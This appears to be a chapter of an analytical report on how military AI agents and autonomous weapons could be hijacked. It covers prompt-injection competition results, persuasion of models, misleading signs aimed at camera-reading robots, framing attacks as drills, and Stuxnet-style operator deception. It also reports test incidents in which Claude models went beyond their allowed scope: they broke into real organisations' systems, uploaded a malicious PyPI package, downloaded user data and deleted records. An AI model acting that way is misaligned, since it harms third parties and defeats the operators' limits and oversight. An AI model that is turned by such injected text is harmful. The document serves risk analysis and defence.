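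Repeated attack attempts are not fully independent. Against Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would have reached 98% by the 20th attempt, but the measured rate was 78.6% by the 200th. Some situations seem to be easy to attack and others very hard, so repetition helps the attacker less than it would if attempts were independent. Even so, 200 attempts raised the attacker's chance of success more than fourfold.

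An attacker who can practise is more dangerous than one who simply keeps trying. At a 0.5% success rate, the competition's roughly 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 would have produced about 60 successes. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same model, those on Claude and GPT models worked at least half the time. An enemy who rehearsed thousands of attacks in private and used only the best one could therefore have a much better chance than 0.5% on the first real try. Rehearsal requires access to the same model, or at least a similar one. The attacks that beat Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, but attacks that had beaten only weak models rarely worked on strong ones.

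Repeating an attack is also harder in war. An enemy who leaves a document to be captured may never learn whether it worked, and each extra document gives the other side another chance to discover one. The 63% figure applies best to an agent that reads a constant flow of messages or web pages, where another attempt takes almost no effort and leaves few clues about who made it.

### Signs in front of a camera

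Some newer robots use models that process both pictures and language, so text can reach them through a camera. In *CHAI* (2025), Burbano and colleagues showed misleading written signs to several such systems. The signs worked up to 68.1% of the time against a drone choosing an emergency landing place, 81.8% against a driving system and 95.5% against software that tracks vehicles from the air. They also worked in roughly nine out of ten runs with a small robotic car in a real building.

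In the tracking test, lettering on the roof of an ordinary car made the software mistake it for a police car. That comes closer to turning a weapon on the wrong target than the camouflage and umbrella tests did. But the drone results came from simulated scenes and images, and the attack works only on software that can read. A small detector trained on pictures of tanks cannot read, so a sign would affect it only as an unfamiliar pattern. Designers who put a language model on a drone to let it follow spoken orders may therefore be adding a weakness that simpler drones do not have.

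### Persuading the model directly

To persuade a model, someone has to talk to it. That could be its usual operator, a disloyal member of staff or an enemy who has captured a terminal. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested whether classic techniques for persuading people work on a model. They held 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, asking it either to insult the user or to explain how to make a regulated drug.

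Half of the prompts used one of seven persuasion principles, such as appealing to an authority or first getting agreement to a smaller request, and the other half made the same requests without one. The model complied with 72.0% of the prompts that used a principle, compared with 33.3% of the others. This can happen without the model feeling flattered or obliged. People in the writing it learned from often give in after such appeals, so similar wording makes a compliant answer more likely.

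These figures do not apply directly to a headquarters in late 2026. GPT-4o mini was a small model even at the time, and a pilot test on the full-sized GPT-4o found much weaker effects. The requests were also mild, and a model that can be persuaded to call someone a jerk might still refuse to change a target. The 0.01% success rate of direct attacks on GPT-6 Sol suggests that arguing alone seldom works on a current model, although OpenAI measured attempts to override a model's rules, not ordinary social pressure.

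Attackers can plant the same appeals in text for an agent to read. Promises of reward and threats of punishment ranked third among the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified, with a success rate of 4.0%. The overall rate was 3.2%, so these appeals helped only a little, if at all.

### A false picture of the situation

A model can do serious harm without any hostile message if it has false information about its environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests. The company later found a fourth incident. Nobody had attacked the models. An outside firm had built exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve secret text. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration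 had left the connection open. Anthropic was also running the models without their usual cyber safeguards, as is standard in these tests.

In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. One of these machines leaked its login details, and the model used them to enter that company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

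Anthropic at first treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept describing the internet as part of the simulation. It withdrew that explanation in a fuller assessment published in September. Its researchers had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of each action in the incident, one at a time and without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly said so for only about 1% of its actions.

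The researchers then restarted the model from points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. When they restarted it just before it committed to the upload, clues that the system was real raised the share of runs in which it said the system was real from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs, regardless of the clues. When they added a line stating that the host was on the public internet and not a replica, it never continued by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

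Reminders quickly lost much of their effect. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the last thing in its context window was a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. An operator who states the limits at the start of a long mission therefore cannot assume that the model will follow them as reliably hours later.

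Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and pursued their task recklessly. This makes the incidents more worrying than a simple case of false information, because Mythos 5 may have been using the simulation to justify carrying on. The evidence for that is indirect, since the researchers inferred it from edited replays, follow-up questions and imperfect tools for reading the model's internal state. But in the replays, changing what the model said about its situation did not reliably change what it did.

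Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the attack was permitted because the company's name resembled the fictional target's and the exercise network could reach it. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. An internal research model investigated whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it was a complete replica. It later realised its mistake and stopped, but in most replays it continued.

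Later models do better but are still not safe. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Other companies' models have the same problem. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that OpenAI's model made unauthorised attacks more often than its predecessors. Both sets of tests were entirely simulated, so models that said they were in a simulation were right, and they might behave differently on a real network. Cutting off a model's internet access would not always be an option either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test for which the institute had deliberately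 given it internet access.

An enemy could deliberately try to give an agent a false picture. In the 2026 injection competition, the most widely successful group of attacks presented the situation as a simulation. Sixty-three nearly identical versions worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Armed forces may be particularly exposed to this trick because they constantly hold exercises, often with software they also use in war. A planted message calling today's strike a drill would be plausible, as would one calling a real enemy attack a drill.

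An enemy's message would usually have less authority than the false statement in Anthropic's tests, which was in the models' own instructions. The enemy would have to plant the same statement in a captured document or an intercepted message and hope the agent believed it.

### What is known about military agents

No armed force appears to have published how often prompt injection succeeds against the agents it uses. Public accounts of Maven do not show which documents a model reads, what tools it has or who checks its work. Estimates of how easily an enemy could turn a military agent therefore depend on tests of email assistants, coding tools and web browsers.

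Some differences favour the armed force. A classified network keeps out the public, who can send an ordinary email assistant anything they like. An enemy also does not know the operator's instructions, whereas the competition entrants could see the full conversation, which helped them greatly. Captured documents often arrive as scans, handwriting or poor translations, any of which might garble a carefully worded attack.

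A closed network cannot keep out all hostile text, because AI agents used for intelligence exist largely to read what the enemy has written. Military tasks also make some harmful actions harder to recognise. A targeting assistant is supposed to propose targets, so a wrong one may look much like the others, whereas a shopping assistant that suddenly tried to transfer money would look odd. Anthropic considered the behaviour in its incidents unlikely in ordinary use because customers do not normally tell Claude to carry out a cyberattack, but a military cyber unit might.

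A military version of a model might also be trained differently and refuse less. That could make it easier to misuse, but not necessarily easier to hijack with injected instructions, because refusing a harmful request and ignoring a stranger's instruction are separate behaviors. The civilian tests give good reason to assume that enemy text can turn an agent that reads it, but they don't show how often this would happen. To measure that, an armed force would have to get skilled attackers to target its own agent, with its real tools and safeguards and with documents like those the force captures.

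## Does more autonomy make a machine easier to hijack?

More autonomy usually requires more software, which may contain mistakes that an attacker can exploit. But a machine that can finish its task alone can also operate without a radio link, which an attacker might otherwise use to reach those mistakes. Whether autonomy makes a weapon easier to hijack therefore depends largely on how many outside inputs the weapon still accepts.

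The fullest argument that autonomy makes hijacking easier comes from Klincewicz (2015), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security*. It has five steps:

1. To behave ethically in war, a machine must judge which facts matter in situations that nobody planned for.
2. Only enormously complex software could make such judgments.
3. Complex software has many bugs, which are errors in a program's logic.
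4. Attackers can use bugs to take control of the machine.
5. The harm from hijacked weapons would far outweigh the good done by removing soldiers who sometimes commit crimes.

He concludes that armed forces should never deploy such weapons, even if engineers manage to build them. He grants that technology will probably overcome most of the machines' present limits, but argues that the software they need to behave well would itself create the weaknesses that attackers look for. For the same reason, he sees a tension between two demands in the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, that they avoid unintended attacks and that they resist tampering.

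### Arkin's ethical governor

Klincewicz was answering Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech. Arkin's 2010 paper *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* gave several reasons why machines might treat civilians better than soldiers do. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a target is uncertain. It has no fear or anger to cloud its decisions. It also need not share people's habit of fitting new information to what they already expect, which Arkin thought had contributed to an American warship shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

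Arkin compared this with a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants, by needlessly damaging property or hitting or kicking someone. Asked whether they would turn in a comrade for hurting or killing an innocent civilian, only 55% of the soldiers and 40% of the marines agreed. Arkin expected machines to do better than this, though not to be perfect.

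His proposed safeguard was an "ethical governor", a program between the software that chooses a weapon's actions and the hardware that carries them out. If the software proposes firing at some vehicles, the governor first turns sensor readings and mission data into simple statements, such as "the target is identified" or "the target is near a hospital". It compares these with a list of prohibitions from the laws of war and the mission's own rules, and blocks the shot if any of them applies. It then looks for an order that requires an attack on this kind of target, and blocks the shot if there is none. Last, it searches the available weapons and firing positions for the combination that would do the least harm to civilians, and blocks the shot if even that harm is too great for the target's military value.

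Arkin's team ran a prototype of the governor in simulation. It blocked an attack on enemy soldiers at a funeral because the cemetery counted as protected cultural property. In another run, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a point to release a bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

Klincewicz objects that the convoy example leaves out the hard part. A list of if-then rules is enough once a machine knows which building is the hospital and which vehicles belong to the enemy, but it is much harder to work those things out in a real town and to know which of them matter. Arkin himself had said that machines were unlikely to identify targets accurately in the fog of war in the near term.

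### The robot and the bomb

Klincewicz uses a story from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's 1984 paper *Cognitive Wheels* to show why the job is so large. A robot called R1 has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too, and it explodes. R1 had the bomb's location in its memory, so better sensors would not have helped. Its program had not inferred that moving the wagon would move the bomb.

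The designers build a second robot, R1D1, that works out the side effects of each plan before acting. The bomb goes off just after R1D1 has proved that pulling the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. Their third robot, R2D1, sorts side effects into relevant and irrelevant ones. It is still outside the room, adding items to its list of things to ignore, when the bomb goes off.

This difficulty is called the frame problem. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines it as the difficulty of explaining how a system with no magic in it can respond to whatever is relevant in its present context. Brute force fails because there are too many combinations of facts to check. A robot that stored 1,000 facts and checked every pair for important consequences would have to check 499,500 pairs, nearly all of them useless, and many consequences depend on more than two facts.

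Klincewicz argues that a machine on a battlefield would sit idle if it examined every possible consequence of a shot, and would act as rashly as R1 if it examined none. He adds that a machine must also connect its internal symbols to the world, for example by recognising that a person in civilian clothes is a disguised fighter. Soldiers also find such cases hard, but they know when to stop thinking about them.

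Many real weapons never face this problem because they are designed for a narrow task. Israel's Harpy, for example, attacks only radars. In *AI and Autonomy in War*, a report from the American research organisation CNA, Lewis (2018) notes that a machine may easily tell a hypersonic missile from an airliner but struggle to tell an insurgent from a local man carrying a gun for self-defence. Lewis proposes certifying each weapon only for settings in which it can make the necessary distinction. This is a good solution for air defence and for Harpy, so Klincewicz's first step does not hold for autonomous weapons in general, though it does for the machines in Arkin's moral case, which are meant to replace soldiers where civilians and fighters mix.

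The claim that only enormously complex software could judge relevance has held up less well. Klincewicz expected a large collection of search programs, each written for one kind of situation, such as a hostage-taking or a fight in a forest. In a footnote, he says he does not explicitly consider solutions that use machine learning, which is now the main way of building such systems. A current language model's response to Dennett's story will normally mention that the bomb is on the wagon, although nobody wrote a rule about wagons for it.

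However, it is easier to spot the relevant fact in a short story than during a long mission. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that it was attacking real systems and mostly ignored it. Learned models have made the frame problem much less of a barrier, but their judgments of relevance are still unreliable.

Learning also moves much of a system's complexity from its code into the model's weights. The program that runs a neural network mostly repeats the same multiplications and can be a few thousand lines long, even if the model has billions of weights. Weights don't contain programming errors in the ordinary sense, so a rule of thumb about bugs per line of code is of little use for them, but trained models are vulnerable to poisoned data and misleading patterns. The system also still needs ordinary code to decode images, run the radio and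 install updates, and bugs in that code are as useful to an attacker as before.

### From a bug to a hijacking

Klincewicz cites research that found a strong correlation between a program's complexity and its number of bugs. He also lists software failures, including the Therac-25 radiation machine, the explosion of an Ariane 5 rocket and a Patriot battery whose rounding error left a barracks unprotected. These cases show that bugs can kill people, but none involved an attacker, so they do not show how often a bug lets somebody take control.

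His best example of the link is the buffer overflow. A program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for incoming data. If it doesn't check the length, a message that is too long spills into neighbouring memory, where the computer may treat part of it as commands. An outsider can then run instructions on the machine without a password.

For this to work, the faulty code has to handle something that the outsider can send. A bug in the part of a drone that reads radio messages is therefore far more dangerous than one in a routine that only ever sees its own battery voltage. The number of flaws an attacker can use is roughly:

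usable flaws = bugs × share that an outsider can reach × share of those that give control

In an invented example, a drone has 2,000 bugs. An outsider can reach 2% of them, and 5% of those give control, so an attacker has two ways in. Engineers then add autonomy software with another 4,000 bugs. If none of these are in code that handles outside input, the drone has three times as many bugs but still only two ways in. If the new software reads messages from other drones and the same percentages apply to its bugs, the number of ways in rises to six. Removing the pilot's radio link at the same time might lower that number.

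These sums weaken Klincewicz's conclusion that autonomous weapons are more likely to be hijacked than any other military system. They do not make a complex weapon safe, because one way in can be enough. Between 2012 and 2017, American testers took over weapons that were not especially autonomous, sometimes by using default passwords. A piloted drone also has to accept steering commands throughout its flight, and these are the kind of message a hijacker wants to send.

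In *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage*, a paper for the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Eckersley (2018) raises a similar concern without relying on the frame problem. Eckersley argues that AI makes hacking more likely wherever it makes military technology more complex. Eckersley adds that if people are absent or far away, they may take longer to notice that an enemy has control, and nobody may be close enough to use a physical off-switch. This second problem exists whether or not autonomy makes the break-in easier.

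Klincewicz argues that any computer can be broken into, so he doubts that any defence can keep up with attackers. He cites the intercepted Predator video and the lost RQ-170, but neither case shows that an enemy has taken command of a military drone.

### Weighing hijacks against misconduct

Even a weapon that somebody will eventually hijack could save lives overall. Klincewicz's last step is a comparison, which can be written as an inequality. Deploying the machines does more harm than good if:

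p × H > M

Here p is the chance of a hijacking in a given year, H is the harm a hijacking would do, and M is the harm from soldiers' misconduct that the machines would prevent that year. The figures in this table are invented, and harm is counted in civilian deaths.

| p | H | Expected deaths from hijacking (p × H) | M | Fewer deaths with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 3 | 15 | Machines |
| 10% | 300 | 30 | 15 | Soldiers |
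| 1% | 3,000 | 30 | 15 | Soldiers |
| 1% | 3,000 | 30 | 50 | Machines |

The verdict changes when p, the yearly chance of hijacking, equals M divided by H. If M is 15 deaths averted and H is 300 deaths at stake, the threshold is 5%. If H is 3,000, it is 0.5%. Nobody can currently estimate p for a real weapon precisely enough to tell whether it is above or below such a threshold.

Klincewicz acknowledges in a footnote that he assumes hijacked weapons would do significantly more harm than soldiers who break the rules, and he leaves the quantitative defence of that assumption outside his article. His claim that the risks "far outweigh" the benefits is therefore a judgment about the sizes of p, H and M, none of which he has measured. Arkin's survey doesn't measure M either, because it counted kicks and damaged property along with worse acts and doesn't show how many of them a machine would have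 avoided. The harm from any mistakes the machines made by themselves would also have to be subtracted from M.

In his 2018 article, Klincewicz tried to fill part of the gap with an analogy to nuclear weapons. He argued that they discouraged great powers from fighting one another directly and pushed conflict towards weaker opponents, who look for small strikes with large political effects. Someone who hijacked an autonomous weapon would likewise choose a target for its political effect. This is a good reason to expect H to be much larger than the harm from a random malfunction, because an attacker selects the worst moment and place, but it is no reason to change the estimate of p.

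The same article includes a case that complicates his conclusion. If a tyrant used autonomous weapons against protesters, he writes, being able to hack the weapons might be the only way to even the odds. Whether a hijacking counts as harm therefore depends partly on who owns the weapon.

When the numbers are this uncertain, it matters who has to prove what. Zając (2024) argues that the burden of proof in the debate over autonomous weapons should fall on different sides for different issues. That seems sensible for hijacking. An armed force has access to its own weapon and can pay skilled people to attack it, so it is reasonable to ask the force for evidence about p. Someone who wants to ban every autonomous weapon, including a radar-hunting missile, should provide evidence that the inequality holds for all of them.

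Lewis judged the real risk from commonly voiced concerns about military AI to be low, but did not examine hacking, so the report does not answer Klincewicz. The concerns it covered were that AI would destroy the world, break the law, leave nobody accountable or fail to tell fighters from civilians. The low rating also rested partly on the assumption that human-level AI was many decades away, which is much weaker now than it was in 2018.

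### Cutting the link

One reply is that a machine without a communication link can't be hijacked through one. Klincewicz considers this and accepts that a sealed weapon would be hard, perhaps impossible, to take over, however many bugs it contained. But he argues that it would also be much less useful. As with an artillery shell, its operators could not call it back or tell it that the situation had changed, so it would suit only stable and predictable places such as open desert or the sea. He also notes that it might still need satellite navigation, which relies on a signal from outside.

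The war in Ukraine has changed that trade-off, because jamming often cuts the link even when the owner wants to keep it. A piloted drone that loses its signal near the target usually misses, while one that can finish the attack alone may still hit. Suppose, again with invented figures, that jamming breaks the link in 60% of attacks and that a pilot hits 70% of the time when the link holds. The piloted drone then hits in 28% of attacks. If onboard guidance can take over when the link fails and hits half the time, the total rises to 58%. Ukraine's Spiderweb drones and Russia's V2U both offer this advantage. It is the main reason both armies build such weapons, and it would remain even if Arkin's argument about misconduct were refuted.

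A drone that flies without a remote pilot can still be misdirected. In 2024, Russia's Shahed drones generally flew to programmed positions, so Ukraine had no steering commands to forge. But the drones relied on satellite navigation, which Ukraine could spoof.

A drone can also avoid that by navigating with its camera, but the camera becomes the enemy's best way to influence it. The owner of a sealed drone also loses the chance to intervene, for example if it mistakes a friendly lorry for an enemy one. Lewis warns that armed forces normally correct many misunderstandings by continuing to talk to one another, and that a weapon out of contact gets no such correction.

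Owners seem to dislike being cut off from their machines, which supports Klincewicz's view of the drawbacks of isolation. Russia, for example, later routed strike drones through Belarusian phone towers. Each link an army restores gives it back some control, but the enemy can attack that link.

Isolation is also rarely complete. A drone that ignores all radio signals in flight has still received its maps, target model and mission from other computers. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a study of automated nuclear systems, makes this point with Stuxnet, the American and Israeli software that sabotaged Iran's nuclear plant at Natanz although the plant's systems were cut off from the internet. An attacker who cannot reach the drone in flight may be able to reach the laptop that prepares it. But the attacker has to succeed before launch and cannot easily respond to what happens afterwards.

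Klincewicz's other complaint about sealed weapons concerns blame. He asks who is responsible if everybody follows the rules in good faith and the weapon still kills innocent people. Lewis answers that an investigation would work as it does after a cruise missile goes wrong, starting with the operator and moving up the chain of command. In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2022 post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, the philosopher Erich Riesen argues that responsibility moves from young soldiers to commanders, manufacturers and governments, where he thinks it belongs.

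Those replies work reasonably well in theory. Klincewicz's question also applies to any autonomous weapon, with or without a link, so it is not specific to isolated ones. But isolation does add a practical difficulty, because a sealed drone sends no record home and usually destroys itself in the attack. Investigators may be unable to tell an honest mistake from a bug or from tampering before launch, in which case they cannot say whether to blame the commander, the manufacturer or an enemy.

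### AI that finds software flaws

When Klincewicz wrote in 2015, finding a usable flaw in unfamiliar software took skilled people a long time, and many bugs went unexploited because nobody had looked for them. AI is removing that protection. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations to secure their own software. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence that June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found that the model's ability to exploit flaws had jumped to about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

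Assessments of AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks have dated quickly. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stated that nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a whole cyberattack in the real world, and that such systems lost track of long sequences of steps. By September, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models got into real organisations' systems during tests.

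The clearest warning for armed forces came from Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who commands the Pentagon's cyber defence. *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’* (Lawrence, 2026) reports a speech in which he said the military had put off maintaining its networks for three decades. Defenders used to concentrate on critical flaws, he said, but AI can now chain together several flaws that look insignificant. He also said the number of zero-days, flaws that attackers learn of before a fix exists, had grown tenfold.

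Chaining matters because the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of flaws. A system with 50 minor flaws has 117,600 possible sequences of three different flaws. Almost all of them lead nowhere, and no human team would try them all, but a program can try a great many. This makes it much riskier to fix the worst flaws first and leave the minor ones for later.

In the reported remarks, Stanton gave no period or source for the tenfold figure, and a commander who wants more maintenance has reason to stress the danger. He was also talking about networks, not weapons. Networks carry the plans, updates and target data that weapons use, but a flaw in an office server does not by itself give anyone control of a drone.

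An owner can use the same tools as an attacker. Geer and colleagues point out in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) that a program that can find and exploit flaws for testing is the same program an attacker would want. The owner has the source code and can search it before the weapon enters service, whereas an enemy may have only a wreck to study. Klincewicz thought states could in principle keep security ahead of weapons development but were unlikely to, because each wants to field its weapons first. Cheap automated searching reduces what a state gives up by securing its weapons before fielding them.

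Repair is the harder part. Geer and colleagues cite an experiment in which a language-model agent, given descriptions of publicly known flaws, exploited most of them without help. Weapons keep such flaws for long periods because fully testing a fix can take months. Suppose a fix takes 13 weeks to reach a weapon. If attackers need six months to turn the published flaw into a working attack, the fix arrives in time. If AI cuts that to two weeks, the weapon is exposed for 11 weeks. An old piloted aircraft with slow updates could easily be more vulnerable than a new autonomous one whose owner can repair it in days.

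Letting AI make the repairs by itself would save time, but Stanton will not allow it on his networks unless people understand what the agent is doing. He gave the example of an infantryman in contact with the enemy whose radio could go dead because an agent had changed a setting.

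## Can a human operator catch a machine that has been turned?

A human operator can catch a turned machine, but usually only with some source of information that the attacker does not control.

Some of the best evidence comes from accidents. American crews who could have held their fire shot down an airliner in 1988 and two friendly jets in 2003, although no enemy had tampered with their equipment. An attacker would want to cause the same mistakes.

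### Operator, moral agent and fail-safe

Scharre describes three roles people play in using today's weapons. The essential operator does something the weapon can't do alone, such as steering it to the target. The moral agent judges whether destroying the target is worth the harm to others. The fail-safe watches for malfunctions or changed circumstances and stops the weapon if necessary.

One officer played all three roles on 17 April 1999, during the air campaign over Kosovo. Headquarters had sent two American F-15E jets to destroy a mobile radar in Serbia. The officer steered a guided weapon towards the coordinates using the picture from its nose camera. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The tape later showed a Serbian Orthodox church and no identifiable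 radar.

The check worked because the coordinates came from headquarters and the picture came from the weapon, so the picture could expose a mistake in the coordinates. It would also have exposed deliberately false coordinates. But if an enemy had replaced the picture with one of a radar, the officer would have had no reason to turn away. Malfunctions also tend to produce odd readings, whereas an attacker can hide any that the attack produces.

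### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, describes what the battery's crew saw. They were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They sent an electronic IFF (identification friend or foe) challenge, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. They received no answer and fired, as their rules for self-defence allowed.

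The symbol was wrong because the computer's criteria for such missiles were so broad that the Tornado's descent fitted them. They covered models from all over the world, not just those that threatened the crew in Iraq. The Tornado did not answer because its IFF had a fault, probably in the power supply, that the cockpit did not display. The battery could not try a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded it. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew knew little about what else was in the sky.

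The three failures Scharre counts as independent, in the computer's identification, the IFF and the crew's judgment, were partly linked. The computer already used the lack of an IFF reply as one of its signs of a hostile missile, so the missing reply gave the crew no new evidence. The inquiry found that a reply would have prevented the mistake. If the crew had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the computer to reclassify it, but the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also weakened officers' skill at keeping track of everything else in the air.

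Commanders responded by putting the launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready", which gave people a chance to check again. That safeguard failed on 2 April. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, an Army psychologist's account of 35 years with the system, explains that radar interference had produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no missile and instead hit a nearby US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

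US Central Command gave a different account, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. It said a battery mistook the jet itself for a missile, and a coordination centre then labelled the jet's path as a missile track. In both accounts, people acted on a false track. If Hawley is right, the officer also did not realise that an order meant as a precaution would fire the weapon.

After the second shooting, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriots, barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. No Patriot launched again during the invasion. Scharre argues that a Patriot nobody could stop might have repeated the Tornado mistake many times. This is plausible because batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training. Soon after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar also locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed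 the radar.

But it was senior officers, not the operators at the screens, who limited the number of deaths. They acted ten days after the first shooting, and had to withdraw Patriot from most of the fighting to do it. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop. An attacker who had turned the batteries might have achieved their aim in less than ten days.

The two shootings also show why a low average error rate is not very reassuring. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot shot down two, or roughly one in 20,500. But Patriot made only 11 engagements, so 18% of them were against friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but not conditions in which friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by 4,000 to one. It recommended giving operators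 more control.

The Army had already been warned. The Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* reports that Patriots reacted to false targets in 1991 without any decision by their crews, and that units later switched to a manual mode. Hawley urged caution about automatic operation in a 1992 paper but failed to persuade the people who designed the system and its training.

### The USS Vincennes

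On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people. *In the Loop?* (Singer, 2009) gives the popular version of the story, in which the ship's Aegis combat system showed the airliner as an Iranian F-14 fighter and the crew trusted the computer over data showing that it was civilian.

The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. It found that Aegis had accurately tracked the aircraft as climbing the whole time, but the crew had trusted one another over their own consoles.

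The F-14 label came from a crew member who, while checking the aircraft's IFF signal, briefly picked up a code that Iranian F-14s used, possibly because the equipment was still set to the range of the airport, where a military aircraft may have been transmitting. The crew member announced an F-14, and that mistaken identification went into the system, where anyone who consulted it could then find it among the other data.

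In the last minute, another crew member repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, although his own console would have shown it climbing. The officer advising the captain passed this on without checking the console in front of him. The captain was also fighting Iranian small boats, one of his guns had jammed, and his large screens could not display live altitude. Once the aircraft came within about ten miles, he had less than a minute to decide.

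Navy medical specialists suggested that the crew member had experienced "scenario fulfilment", in which people who feel sure what is happening may reject readings that don't fit. Two senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. General George Crist thought it might have been pivotal, while Admiral William Crowe doubted that it was decisive when so much else looked threatening.

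The Navy had reasons to defend an expensive new system, but this finding rests on recorded data and was unfavourable to the crew. The case suggests that an attacker might need to plant only one false label, because the crew could then fill in the rest of the false account themselves, even with accurate data in front of them.

### Automation bias in experiments

Researchers measure automation bias by giving people a computer aid that is sometimes wrong and comparing their errors with those of people who work without it. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students watch gauges in a simple flight simulation. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students using it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who faced the same events without an aid. These were errors of omission, in which people did nothing because the computer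 raised no alarm. Students with the aid also made errors of commission, following its wrong advice although accurate gauges contradicted it.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an identification task with a national-security setting. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. This suggests that a short introduction to AI could make operators trust it more without improving their judgement. But the participants were members of the public, and no lives depended on their answers.

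Evidence about trained crews is less precise. After 2003 the Army taught Patriot operators that the system could be wrong. Hawley reports that similar incidents still occurred when the Army tested software upgrades, especially when events did not follow the test script, but he gives no rates. He also doubts that more operator control is enough by itself. People are poor at watching a machine that almost always works, and an Army general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Training had also not become much longer.

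### Deceiving the operator through the machine

The two kinds of error correspond to two ways of deceiving an operator through the machine. An attacker can corrupt the machine's conclusions, for example with a poisoned model or a false position signal, so that it recommends the wrong target and the operator approves it. Or the attacker can keep the display looking normal while the machine does something harmful, so that the operator does not intervene. In either case, even a loyal, calm and careful operator may do what the attacker wants.

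Stuxnet used the second method at Iran's Natanz plant. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, found that one version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop during the attack. Checking the screens more often would not have helped operators detect it. The Pentagon testers who took over weapon operators' terminals were well placed to try something similar, though there appears to be no public record of an enemy doing this to a weapon's crew in battle.

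Deception can also begin before the operator sees a target. Watson argues in *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality* that algorithms increasingly determine which information commanders see and which options look feasible, so corrupted data can shape a decision even if the commander keeps full authority. Watson doesn't measure this effect, but the argument fits targeting software well, because an operator who can reject a wrong target on a list still has little chance of noticing that a real one is missing.

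Patriot crews now learn to ask the system why it has classified a track as hostile. This is sensible protection against accidental errors, because the answer may reveal weak evidence. It protects much less against an attacker who controls the system and may also control the answer.

### When a human check works

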